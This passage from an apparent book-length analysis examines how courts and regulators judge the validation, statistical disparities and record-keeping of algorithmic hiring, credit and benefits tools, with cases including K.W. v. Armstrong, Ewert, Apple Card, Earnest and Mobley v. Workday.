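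In *M.O.C.H.A. Society v. City of Buffalo* (2012), Black firefighters challenged an exam for promotion to fire lieutenant, which the state's civil service department had written for use by many cities. They objected that the job analysis contained no data specific to Buffalo. The Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's finding that the exam was job-related. The state's analyst had testified that a study of fire departments across New York found that lieutenants did much the same critical work everywhere. The court held that data from the workplace in question make the employer's case easier but are not legally required.

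Psychologists have long disagreed about how much local evidence an employer needs. From the late 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that validity results differ between workplaces mostly because the samples are small, and that tests of general ability predict performance in nearly every job. On that view, repeating the study at each firm wastes money. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and cut the estimated average correlation between such tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, because earlier researchers had corrected too much for the low scorers missing from their samples. The lower figure still supports some borrowing of results, but it comes from decades of research on one type of test, and no comparable research exists for a new model that scores CVs.

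### The definition in Regulation B

Lenders have a written definition to work from. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the current text of Regulation B, a credit scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
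2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical principles and methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically with appropriate statistical methods, and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

The Bureau's 2026 rule did not change this definition. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes, including the removal of the effects test, and the scoring definition is not among them.

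The definition has a narrower effect than its wording suggests. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that it determines which systems may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, and even those may not count age against someone who is 62 or older. A system that fails any of the four conditions is a "judgmental system". The lender may still use it, but may consider age only to assess a pertinent element of creditworthiness. So a poorly validated model that ignores age does not violate this part of the regulation, though a bank's supervisors may still object to it under their own guidance on model risk.

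As a description of good evidence, however, the definition is more exact than any of the employment cases about what should happen after launch. The CFPB sets no fixed interval for revalidation but suggests checking whether borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments as often as the model predicts, or whether recent applicants still resemble the people on whom the lender validated the model. A lender may buy a system or build one from several lenders' pooled data, but it must validate the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer meets the definition for that lender, even if it works well for others.

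The Federal Reserve's *12 CFR Part 202*, a parallel version of Regulation B, still has a footnote stating that Congress intended the effects test of *Griggs* and *Albemarle* to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. If the borrower from the first section persuades a court that the footnote is right and the CFPB is wrong, his lender will have to defend its model much as an employer defends a test.

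### Idaho's budget tool

The fullest judicial examination of the data behind a benefits formula took place in Idaho and concerned people in the same position as the woman whose care hours fell. Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly spending limit for each adult with a developmental disability who lives at home or in the community. An assessor interviews the person and fills in a form, and software then starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments.

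The state had worked out these amounts from past records, and many of the records were bad. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho counted them in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016):

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After the state discarded about 1,300 plainly erroneous records | about 2,212 |
| After it removed 643 whose Medicaid numbers matched nothing in its systems | about 1,569 |
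| Loaded into the statistical software, after further removals of incomplete or unbelievable records | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the unbelievable records listed a budget of $24 million for a participant. The software rejected the final 265 records, and the state did not find out why. A later analysis showed that those records lacked crucial assessment data.

By the ruling's own counts, the state used 733 of the 3,512 records in the original sample, so 79% went unused, not the 66% the ruling gives. The judge probably started from the 2,212 records that survived the first discard, of which 67% went unused, since the reasons he gave for the 66% leave out the plainly erroneous records. The error understates the problem, so it does not weaken his conclusion.

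The state replied that the losses were irrelevant because the final sample was statistically significant. Chief Judge Winmill answered that, even if this were true, so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown errors and a lack of quality control. The state's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because that region had changed how it kept its database.

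A bigger sample reduces the error that comes from picking people at random, but the records in Idaho did not go missing at random. If people in the underrepresented region needed more expensive care, the formula's estimates would be too low however many records remained. Winmill did not find that this had happened. The state could have checked by comparing the discarded records, where legible, with the ones it kept.

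The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than their authorised budget, but Winmill wrote that "averages do not negate specifics". The state's programme manager had estimated that about 15% of participants might need a larger budget than the tool gave them, and its analyst had estimated up to 10%. In a programme of about 3,600 people, that is about 540 people by the first estimate and up to 360 by the second.

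He then turned to what the state had done since launch. It knew that it needed to recalculate the tool every year and had not done so. Nor had it ever checked how many people received too little, or whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. People could once ask for a person to reconsider the tool's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered went up before the state abolished that stage. That rate can't be applied to the whole programme, because the people with the most to complain about were presumably the likeliest to ask. The state could have produced the true rate if it had tested its tool, but it had no other figure to offer. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test regularly and had stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit ran.

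Winmill ruled that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and so violated due process. The parties' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool, and he could not settle the dispute without a hearing. He therefore ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. He stressed that he was not requiring perfection. The ruling is a summary judgment by one trial court, so other courts need not follow it, but the damaging facts came almost entirely from the state's own staff and records.

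### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

In Idaho there was evidence that the tool produced bad results, but in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) there was almost no evidence either way. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. He argued that nobody had shown the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, although the scores could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

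The trial judge agreed with Ewert. The Federal Court of Appeal did not, because he had not proved that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada restored his win by seven votes to two. The prison service has a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". Chief Justice Wagner held that this duty covers test scores and that the service had breached it. The service had known of doubts about the tools since 2000 but kept using them without doing the research that would confirm or remove those doubts. The dissenting judges read this as a duty to keep accurate records, which would not extend to the quality of a psychological test.

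Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had to prove that the tools were arbitrary or put Indigenous prisoners at a disadvantage, and the missing research counted against him. He won his statutory claim because of the same missing research, since the wording of the statute put a duty to check on the prison service. The Court declared that the service had broken the law. It did not order the service to abandon the tools, but made clear that the service could not keep using them without researching whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners.

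### A study of Calder's tool

These judges and regulators repeatedly considered the quality of the data, the people the tool was tested on, the use it was tested for, and whether it was revalidated. Calder would have difficulty on all four points.

Calder's data leave out the applicants it turned away. If it hires only people who score 60 or more, a later study of the supervisors it hired cannot show how someone who scored 57 would have done. Lenders have the same problem, because a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay. Calder could avoid it by scoring applicants for some months without showing recruiters the scores, then comparing them with performance a year or two later. That would delay the benefit of the tool, which is probably why an employer would rather rely on the developer's study.

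Suppose Calder hires 80 supervisors a year and 20 of them are women. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and few selection methods predict performance that well. Calder therefore could not show from one year's hiring that the tool predicts women's performance. It would need pooled results from similar employers, which the Buffalo decision allows if the jobs are really alike. After *Albemarle* and *Ewert*, Calder would be unwise to present a study of mostly male supervisors as proof that the tool works for everyone.

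The pass mark needs its own justification. A study showing that people who score 80 make better supervisors than people who score 40 does not by itself justify a pass mark of 60. If an applicant who filled in the questionnaire twice would typically get scores four or five points apart, the difference between 57 and 60 is mostly noise. Calder could have recruiters read the files of applicants who score just below 60, or produce evidence that performance drops off at that score.

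Finally, the developer may retrain its model several times a year, so a study of an earlier version may in effect concern a different tool. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a study has no expiry date, but employers should review whether it is still current. Calder needs to know which version scored the worker 57 and whether anyone has tested that version.

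## Statistical evidence of unequal outcomes

Calder Freight's tool passed 50% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Calder does not have to produce a validation study until the warehouse worker persuades the court that this gap is large enough, and unlikely enough to be due to chance, to count as a disparate impact. American agencies and courts mostly use two tests to decide this, and the tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool.

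### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Calder's tool passed women at 70% of the rate for men, which is below this threshold.

A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap. Even if sex made no difference to selection, the two rates would rarely match exactly, and the standard error measures how far apart luck would typically put them. Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives a number called z:

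z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance an implausible explanation, and lower courts have used that range since.

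| Applicants | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in each group | 50% and 47% | 0.94 | Passes | 4.2 | Yes |
| 20 in each group | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Fails | 1.0 | No |
| Calder: 6,000 men, 4,000 women | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | Fails | 14.8 | Yes |

The ratio of selection rates takes no account of how many people applied. The employer selected 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, and selecting one more from the second group would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80, enough for the tool to pass. For a given gap, the z figure grows with the number of applicants, so a large employer can have a gap that is almost certainly real but only three percentage points wide.

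Under the guidelines, a gap too small to fail the four-fifths test can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Courts have departed from the guidelines on some details. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a hair drug test that about 1.3% of Black employees and 0.3% of white employees failed. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, far above four-fifths, although Black employees failed about four times as often. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Boston, held that the officers had shown a disparate impact because the gap was statistically significant, and that they did not also have to show that it was large. The city then had to justify the test.

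A four-fifths ratio therefore does little to show that outcomes are lawful when an employer has thousands of applicants. If an employer has only forty, the lack of a significant gap is also weak evidence, because a test on so few people would miss most gaps. If the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, the four-fifths rule would lose its federal text, but the significance tests would remain because they come from court decisions.

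Employers have also tried to defend a gap at one stage of selection by pointing to balanced results at the end. Connecticut gave a written test to state employees seeking promotion to supervisor, and 54% of Black candidates passed compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the final figures were not a defence to a claim about the test, because Title VII protects each candidate whom the test kept out. Under that ruling, Calder could not defend its tool by showing that its recruiters hired plenty of women from the files they opened.

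### Choosing whom to compare

Both tests need a pool of people whom the organisation could have selected, and the choice of pool can decide the case. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a suburban school district near St. Louis that had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. In the whole area, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. But the city of St. Louis was making a special effort to recruit Black teachers. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which area to use. The government alleged intentional discrimination, but the arithmetic is the same in disparate impact cases.

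Online hiring makes the applicant pool easier to count but harder to interpret. Calder knows who applied, but if an algorithm like Meta's showed Calder's advertisement mainly to men, the women who applied may be unusually determined and well qualified, and the pass rates may understate the true disadvantage. An applicant may also apply to dozens of firms that rent the same tool, which complicates the pool in cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*.

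Experts then argue about which differences between applicants to hold constant. The usual method is regression, which estimates how much of the gap remains among people who are alike in other respects. Suppose Calder's expert finds that male applicants had more years of supervisory experience, and that the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6 among applicants with equal experience. This is a good answer to a claim that the tool penalises career breaks. But if the worker objects to the weight the tool gives to experience, holding experience constant removes the effect she is complaining about, and Calder has to use a validation study to show that experience matters that much.

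Either side can use an imperfect regression as evidence. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about the pay of Black agricultural advisers in North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that leaving out some measurable factors normally affects a regression's weight but not its admissibility. A party challenging a regression makes a stronger argument by adding the missing factor and showing that the result changes than by only pointing out the omission.

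### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

Calder asks applicants their sex, but the borrower's lender usually may not. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex on an application for a credit card or personal loan, although most mortgage lenders must collect both. When lenders haven't collected race, analysts estimate it, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods.

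For example, a surname might be shared by equal numbers of Black and white people. If a neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds that a resident with that surname is Black rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so the method gives a 75% probability that the person is Black. The analyst then uses these probabilities as weights when calculating approval rates.

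Estimating race from surnames and addresses produces systematic errors. A Black family with a common surname in a mostly white suburb will count as probably white. If such families are richer than the average Black family, the applicants classed as probably Black will look poorer than Black applicants really are, and the measured gap in outcomes may be too wide. In 2013 the CFPB relied on such estimates when it accused the car lender Ally of letting dealers charge minority borrowers more. Ally settled for $98 million without admitting the claims, and lenders have complained about the method ever since. But an imperfect estimate is better evidence than none, especially if the analyst checks the method against mortgage data, where borrowers have stated their race.

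### Searching a credit model for a less discriminatory alternative

Many models can predict default about equally well because their inputs overlap. If income, savings and length of employment carry similar information, a model that relies mostly on income can be almost as accurate as one that relies mostly on savings, but approve different people. Searching among such models can therefore often find one with a smaller disparity.

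A lender would usually search in this way:

1. It trains its ordinary model without race or sex as inputs and measures the accuracy, often as the probability that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.
2. It fixes the share of applicants it will approve and calculates the ratio of approval rates between groups.
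3. It trains hundreds of variants. It can drop or replace inputs, limit the influence of any one of them, or penalise the disparity during training.
4. It discards the variants that lose too much accuracy, and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest.
5. It tests that model again on loans that played no part in the search, since the best of several hundred models will have been partly lucky.

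Suppose the search at the borrower's lender produces these models, with invented figures:

| Model | AUC | Black approval rate as a share of white |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.740 | 0.72 |
| A | 0.739 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.733 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.718 | 0.91 |

If the lender will give up no more than 0.002 of AUC, it adopts model A, which still fails the four-fifths rule. At a limit of 0.01 it adopts model B, and at 0.025 it adopts model C. The search therefore cannot settle the legal question, because someone has to choose the limit first. Until July 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether the lender's business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact, and the commentary set no numerical limit. The online lender Upstart and the outside monitor of its model reached an impasse over this question.

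The choice is easier to judge in dollars than in AUC. Suppose model B would raise defaults from 500 to 520 on 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, and the lender loses $6,000 on each default. The lender would lose an extra $120,000, or 0.12% of the money lent. The lender can argue that this is a real loss every year, while the borrower can argue that it is a small cost for raising the ratio from 0.72 to 0.84.

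Some analysts would treat two models as equally accurate if the difference between them is within statistical error. That error depends on how many loans the lender has for testing. A small lender would have to accept large losses of accuracy because its tests are imprecise, while a very large one could reject almost any alternative for being slightly less accurate.

An expert who searches for a better model after a lawsuit starts can use records of who defaulted, and can often find one that would have done better on those particular loans. That is weak evidence that the lender could have found it at the time. A record of the lender's search before launch, including the variants it rejected and why, would be much stronger evidence for or against the lender.

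Opponents object that these searches make lenders take account of race. The finished model does not use an applicant's race and gives the same score to two people with the same data, but the lender chose it partly for its effect on racial groups. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven throwing out results after people had taken the exam, but it also said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A search before launch looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results, although the Court has never ruled on such a search.

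### Apple Card

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided who got a card and set credit limits. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination.

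The investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the launch until the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the investigators found no policy that treated women differently. The bank had a programme to check its model for the use of prohibited characteristics and for disparate impacts. For each complainant the department asked about, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments.

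Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories. One spouse might be named on the mortgage, or hold several cards while the other held one. Twitter users compared husbands with wives and assumed their finances were identical, whereas the regression compared people with similar records.

The sample was large enough for the result to be informative. If about half the applicants were women and the bank approved about half of everyone, a raw gap in approval rates of only a third of a percentage point would have been statistically significant. But the department did not publish its controls or coefficients, or explain how it identified women when lenders generally may not ask card applicants their sex. Outsiders cannot check the calculation the way they could check the university's login times in the Proctorio case. They have to trust the department, which regularly examines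 banks for lending discrimination and had no obvious reason to favor Goldman Sachs.

The regression is better evidence about whether the bank treated similar men and women equally than about whether its criteria disadvantaged women without good reason. If women tend to have fewer loans in their own names, a model that rewards a long and varied credit history will give them lower limits, and a regression that controls for credit history will not show this. The department wrote that lenders may lawfully consider such factors, and that these factors can carry past discrimination into present scores. It called for stronger laws but did not report any search for a less discriminatory model.

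The report did criticise how the bank treated customers. Applicants could not appeal their credit terms for six months, and a customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's limit. The bank seemed unprepared for the surprise its model would cause, and was under pressure to launch by a set date. The bank dropped the six-month wait soon after the tweets. In June 2020 the companies launched a programme that gave rejected applicants steps to follow to qualify. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card.

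### Earnest

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, over a model that the state said the company had never tested for disparate impact. Earnest paid $2.5 million under the settlement, called an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The company denied breaking the law, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate at the applicant's college or university. A borrower with a good salary and no missed payments could lose points because other people from the same institution had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms, but it published no figures. It did not claim that the default rate had no predictive value, and the settlement does not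 resolve whether Earnest could have predicted defaults as well without it. Until June 2023, another rule automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

Staff had also selected the model's variables by judgment, and until 2018 underwriters could overrule its recommendations without a written policy on when to do so. The state alleged that a later model, for new student loans, was partly designed to copy those decisions. Like Calder's tool, the later model may therefore have learned the biases of the people it copied.

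Goldman Sachs had data and a testing programme to show the regulator, and the settlement requires Earnest to build something similar. Earnest must test its underwriting models every year and after certain events, which may include a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of every underwriting model, with its training data, settings, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the decision, the price and, for loans it made, whether the borrower fell behind on payments.

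Those records link each prediction to what happened afterwards, so an investigator could use them to test for a disparity and to search for a less discriminatory model. Earnest agreed to stop using the school default rate and the immigration rule, and must report regularly on its compliance, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement contains no four-fifths threshold or limit on lost accuracy, so Earnest must still work out for itself what counts as passing a test.

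### Executive Order 14281 and the new Regulation B

The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn from this kind of testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs agencies and cannot amend a statute, so the CFPB rewrote its own regulation. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Under the new text, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test, and neutral criteria are unlawful only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to favour or disfavour a protected group.

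In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues against disparate-impact liability in credit mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment and housing law because Congress had used phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", and the credit statute contains no such phrase. The Bureau also argues that fear of liability may push lenders to avoid new products or to adjust their policies by race, which would raise constitutional problems, and that liability could burden developers of AI models that might widen access to credit.

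Critics reply that Congress banned discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court had used similar words in *Griggs*. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts could consider the effects of lenders' practices, and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The complaint argues that without liability for effects, a model can build past discrimination into new decisions without anyone having to justify it.

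The critics' best precedent is a 2015 Supreme Court decision that read the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in home lending to cover disparate impact, even though that ban also lacks a phrase about effects. The Bureau responds that an exemption for property appraisers in the same section of that act would be pointless if the ban covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has no comparable provision.

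Some commenters found support for liability based on unequal outcomes in the Act's instruction that courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that this could refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that the Act also requires notices, which lenders can omit or get wrong by accident. The textual case for the rule is therefore serious, although the rule sets aside an interpretation that agencies had held since 1977 and two federal appeals courts had accepted.

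Several commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating race to check their own compliance, and others asked it to state that statistical gaps alone do not prove intent. The Bureau declined both requests and left the second question to the courts. Lenders were therefore unsure about their own testing.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and neither has produced a ruling on it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis that the rule makes less necessary, and say they have already lost work. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). That law-firm blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and says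 the Bureau may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

### What survives

Disparate impact claims in housing rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so they would remain available even if the Department of Housing and Urban Development repeals its own disparate impact regulation, as it proposed in January 2026. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the Fair Housing Act covers home equity loans and second mortgages as well as loans to buy a home. The Act does not cover ordinary car loans or credit cards.

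State law can still support disparate impact claims. Courts and state agencies have read the fair lending statutes of New York and Illinois to allow them, and Greenberg Traurig reports that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. Massachusetts accused Earnest of violating both the federal credit statute and state consumer protection law, and a similar case today could rely on the state law. National lenders therefore still have reason to test their models.

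Title VII itself provides for disparate impact claims in employment, so neither the order nor the CFPB's rule affects the claim against Calder. The worker can bring it without the EEOC's support, and the gap in pass rates would be enough to require Calder to justify its tool.

Even if a court eventually strikes down the CFPB rule, a lender that refused someone a personal loan after 21 July 2026 can raise a good faith defence to a federal disparate impact claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that acted in good faith in conformity with a CFPB rule, including one that a court later finds invalid.

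## Records and disclosure in litigation

Calder Freight can calculate its pass rates or commission a validation study only if someone kept the scores. The worker's lawyers need the same records, some of which may be on the developer's servers. In 2026, two American magistrate judges, who handle the early stages of federal cases, decided what companies had to disclose about tools of this kind. One case concerns hiring software and the other health insurance, and the claimants obtained very different material.

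### Records made at the time

Judges usually give more weight to a document someone wrote while making a decision than to an explanation the same person gives after a lawsuit has begun. Memories fade, and by then the witness knows which answer would help. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute over investment advice, the English judge George Leggatt advised judges in commercial cases to place little or no reliance on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and to base findings on documents and known or probable facts instead.

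American federal courts normally exclude hearsay but admit business records made as a regular practice at or near the time of the events they describe. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway company wanted to use a statement that its engine driver, who died before the trial, had given two days after a collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit it, because the primary use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". The mill's eve-of-trial study in *Albemarle* drew suspicion for a similar reason. Federal agencies face a stricter rule under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), where a court judges an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

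Organisations that use machine learning have a further reason to keep records as they go. If Calder runs the worker's CV through today's version of the tool and gets 63, that does not show why last year's version gave her 57. Calder can repeat the original calculation only if it or the developer kept the old version and the exact inputs.

A useful record of the worker's application would hold the following, with invented details:

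| Item | Entry for the worker | What a court could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use since 3 March | Whether the validation study covers the tool that scored her |
| Inputs | Her CV and answers, as the tool read them | Whether the tool misread her two years of caring for a parent |
| Settings | Pass mark of 60 | Whether Calder or the developer made the choice she objects to |
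| Score | 57, with the date and time | Whether she fell below the mark, and how her group fared |
| Reviewer's action | No recruiter opened the file | Whether a person took any part in the decision |
| Later changes | Calder lowered the pass mark to 55 in June | What Calder learned, and when |

Calder might hesitate to write down the last item because a change can look like an admission. In US federal courts, however, a claimant generally cannot use a later fix to prove negligence, though she may be able to use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer setting was feasible.

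Employers tend to neglect the settings of their hiring software, but in *Mobley v. Workday* those settings help determine who is in the case. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Judge Lin reasoned in 2024 that an employer who sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet does not make the spreadsheet's maker its agent. The group of older applicants she later let sue together therefore leaves out anyone screened only on an employer's own criteria. Strydom adds that an employer will struggle to justify a configuration that nobody wrote down, especially if the person who chose it has left.

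The claimant's own records can matter too. Mobley had rejection emails that arrived outside business hours, some within an hour of his application. Judge Lin cited the timing when she found it plausible that software was rejecting him automatically.

A record made at the time can still be wrong, as Horizon's false shortfalls were. It can show what the system did, but establishing whether the system should have done it requires validation.

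### Workday's bias tests

Candidate Skills Match, one of the Workday tools in dispute, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in a CV and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. Workday tested it for bias. In April 2026 the applicants asked the court to order Workday to produce the test data, code and results, along with data on the people who had applied through Workday's customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the request on 29 May.

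According to Favro's *AI Governance*, the judge found that Workday's bias tests had some value as evidence, even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. But she held that all of them were protected by attorney-client privilege, which shields communications made to obtain legal advice from disclosure to the other side. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday had represented that its lawyers curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not sent the data to any regulator. An in-house lawyer supported this with a detailed declaration, and Workday had shown the tests only to people who needed them for legal advice.

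The applicants argued that privilege covers communications and not facts, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). They said that "parking an attorney on a datafile" did not make technical work privileged, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. Beeler relied instead on a 2004 ruling from Georgia, which held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

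This reasoning fits the choice of data better than the results. Suppose a lawyer picks 10,000 applications to test, and the tool rates 50% of the men and 35% of the women as a good match. The choice of applications may reveal a legal strategy, but the two percentages are also measurements of a product.

The applicants also argued that Workday had given up its privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing an outside auditor some test data for another tool, Spotlight. Beeler rejected this argument. Maatman and colleagues report that she held Workday had not lost its privilege just by telling the public that it tested for bias.

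The protection depends heavily on what the lawyers did. Favro contrasts the ruling with two others in which judges refused to treat AI material as privileged. One concerned 31 documents that a criminal defendant had generated with a consumer chatbot, and the other concerned a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs that the court regarded as a business document. Judge Lin let Beeler's privilege ruling stand on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". Under that deferential standard, she did not have to decide whether she would have ruled the same way.

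The applicants also failed to get the customers' data. Under the federal rules, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Beeler held that Workday had no legal right to demand the data from its customers, although its standard contract let it disclose their information when the law required. Meanwhile, some subpoenaed employers were telling the applicants to ask Workday. Lin sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the data anyway, because the data sit on its servers. In July the court found that it did not, because customers keep the data in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely entering, according to Strydom.

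Workday did have to produce its own workforce filings, which are its EEO-1 reports, where large employers count their staff by job category, race and sex, and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler thought the filings relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. Maatman and colleagues report that in June Lin struck out the applicants' separate theory that Workday is liable as an employer in its own hiring, because they had not obtained permission to add it. Beeler's reasoning did not depend on that theory, since she had found the filings relevant whether Workday was an employer or an agent.

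The EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for the tests. They count employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from them. They also leave out age, the basis of the only claim Lin has so far let proceed on behalf of a group.

Workday is now using the missing data in its defence. The applicants asked Lin on 14 September to certify wider class claims, and on 10 November Workday opposed this and moved to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery do not record it. Lin has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

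Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This proves little either way, because most applications to either group would end in rejection or silence. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the applicants, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. A proper comparison needs scores, ages and outcomes for everyone who applied, and Workday's customers hold most of that data.

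### UnitedHealth's review board

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that they used a program called nH Predict to refuse payment for nursing home care under private Medicare plans. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Judge Tunheim held that federal law displaced several of the claims but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the main question is whether those people made the decisions.

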